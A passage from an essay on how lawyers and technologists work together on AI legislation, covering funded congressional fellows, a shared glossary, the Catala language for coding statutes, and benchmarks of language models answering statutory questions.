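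That funding is also the main source of criticism. In October 2023, Politico reported that Horizon was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, with money from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms, and would favour licensing rules that suited the largest AI companies. Two months later, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, which also have an interest in what Congress does about AI, had helped to fund a group of AI fellows from the science association.

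A fellow can influence an office without taking orders from a funder. When a legislator asks who understands model evaluations, the fellow will probably suggest people they already know. Offices can reduce this influence by disclosing who pays the fellow and consulting other experts. They could also pay technical staff themselves, which would remove the outside funder but require Congress to spend more on staff.

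These schemes, which place technologists in legislative offices, count their fellows and often how many stay in public service. Neither number measures whether fellows improve bills. No published study appears to compare legislative drafts from offices with and without fellows. A fair comparison would be difficult, because an office that asks for a technologist probably already cares about getting technology right. If more offices applied than a scheme could serve, it could assign some fellows by lottery. Lawyers and engineers could then look for errors in bills from offices that won and lost the lottery, without knowing who had worked on them.

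### A common glossary and a common page

Some misunderstandings come from words that both fields use in different senses. GenLaw, which began as a workshop on generative AI and law at a machine learning conference in 2023, published a glossary of technical and legal terms to help with this. A glossary takes little effort to write, and a reader can look up one word without taking a course.

"Privacy" is a good example of a word that means different things in the two fields. Computer scientists often use differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a result. For every possible set of results, adding or removing that person's record must satisfy

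Pr(result with her record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result without her record)

and the same must hold with the two sides exchanged. A smaller ε gives more protection. If ε is 0.1, her record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records and meets this limit. An engineer can fairly say that the training was private. A lawyer may still ask whether the hospital had any right to use the records for this purpose, whether it told the patients, and how long it kept the data, none of which the formula covers. A patient might also agree to let the hospital publish her story under her name, which would reveal a great deal about her without breaking the law. If a bill required "privacy-preserving training", engineers and lawyers could each feel sure they understood it but expect different things.

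People can learn from a definition that a word like this has more than one meaning, but not which meaning applies in a particular statute. As with "disparate impact", a researcher may find a neat definition and look no further. No one seems to have tested whether people who use the GenLaw glossary make fewer mistakes.

Catala, which Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko described in 2021, is a programming language for turning legislation into software. A lawyer and a programmer work through the law together and put the code for each provision directly below its text. If the legislature changes a paragraph, they know which lines of code to revisit.

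Catala also handles exceptions the way statutes do. American tax law, for example, generally lets people who sell their main home exclude up to $250,000 of profit from their income. Married couples who file together and meet certain conditions can exclude up to $500,000. A programmer writes the $250,000 limit as the general case and the larger one as an exception. A qualifying couple with a $400,000 profit owes no tax on it, but a program that missed the exception would calculate tax on $150,000. If two exceptions apply at once and the law doesn't say which one wins, the program reports a conflict, and the lawyer has to find out what the legislature meant.

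Adding a law student did not remove the basic errors in the bankruptcy experiment, where the partners tended to divide the work. Catala makes dividing the work harder, because the lawyer and the programmer have to agree on the same few lines. Its designers tried it on the American tax rule and on French family benefits, and found a bug in the official software for the French benefits. The bug is firmer evidence than most of these remedies can offer, because people can check it against the law. The designers also reported that the lawyers and programmers came to understand the legislation better, but they did not compare the pairs with people who worked another way.

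The method suits laws that set out calculations. A lawyer and a programmer could use Catala to work out whether a model exceeds SB 1047's thresholds for computing power and cost. They could not use it to decide what "reasonable care" requires, only to mark where a person has to make that judgment. The method also needs both of them to work on every page, which is much easier to justify for a benefits system with millions of users than for a bill that may change next week.

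### Language models as legal readers

A researcher can now ask a language model what a clause means and get an answer in seconds. This helps with the two habits that caused much of the trouble in the bankruptcy experiment: looking up legal terms as if they were ordinary words, and not looking beyond the text. Mowshowitz used Anthropic's Claude to explain reasonable care and encouraged readers to ask a model their own questions. Green-Lowe recommends using models to check draft bills.

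Their own examples suggest some caution. Claude's explanation was mostly sound and mentioned industry practice, the size of the risk and the cost of precautions. But it also listed "good faith efforts", which could lead a reader to think that sincerity is enough. Mowshowitz asked Gemini what counted as a new "feature" that would require another training permit under the CAIP bill. Gemini suggested that even a button for clearing the chat history might count, and he found that it had trouble keeping the issues straight. The draft was unclear, so Gemini's confusion was useful evidence of problems in the text as well as in the model.

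In 2025, Hariri and Ho at Stanford built LaborBench, a benchmark that tests language models on statutes. They based it on a compilation of every state's unemployment insurance rules that lawyers at the US Department of Labor had spent months preparing. A standard system that searched the statutes and gave the relevant passages to a language model answered about 70% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

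In a 2026 follow-up, Ho and other Stanford researchers tested their own statutory research tool and two commercial ones.

| System | Yes-or-no questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% |
| Standard search and language model | 70% |
| Stanford's statutory research tool | 83%, or 92% after corrections to the answer key |

When the researchers examined their tool's apparent mistakes, they found that in many cases it had correctly identified provisions the government's lawyers had missed. The real mistakes included confusing related legal concepts, misreading exceptions and failing to find the relevant provision, which are much the same mistakes that people make. The researchers had built the best-performing tool themselves, so an independent test would be useful.

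Even at 92% accuracy, a researcher who asks ten questions about a bill has only about a 43% chance of getting ten right answers, if the errors are independent. At 83%, the chance is about 16%. The tests covered laws already in force, on a subject that lawyers have written about for decades. A pending AI bill is harder in one respect, because the model may have been trained on an older version, and easier in another, because the user can supply the whole text. But if that text includes deleted words that have lost their strike-through lines, the model may treat them as part of the bill, as a person might.

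Legal research tools can also cite sources that do not support their answers. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 and reported in 2025 that the products gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable, so some of these figures are probably out of date.

None of these tests involved a researcher trying to understand a bill. The closest evidence is a 2025 randomised trial in which law students did legal tasks with and without AI help. The tools made them considerably more productive and often improved their work, although one of the two also introduced more invented material. Law students have some chance of recognising an invented case or a misplaced exception. But most of the computer scientists in the bankruptcy experiment were happy to publish tools that gave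 wrong advice, so they might have accepted a model's wrong answer just as readily.
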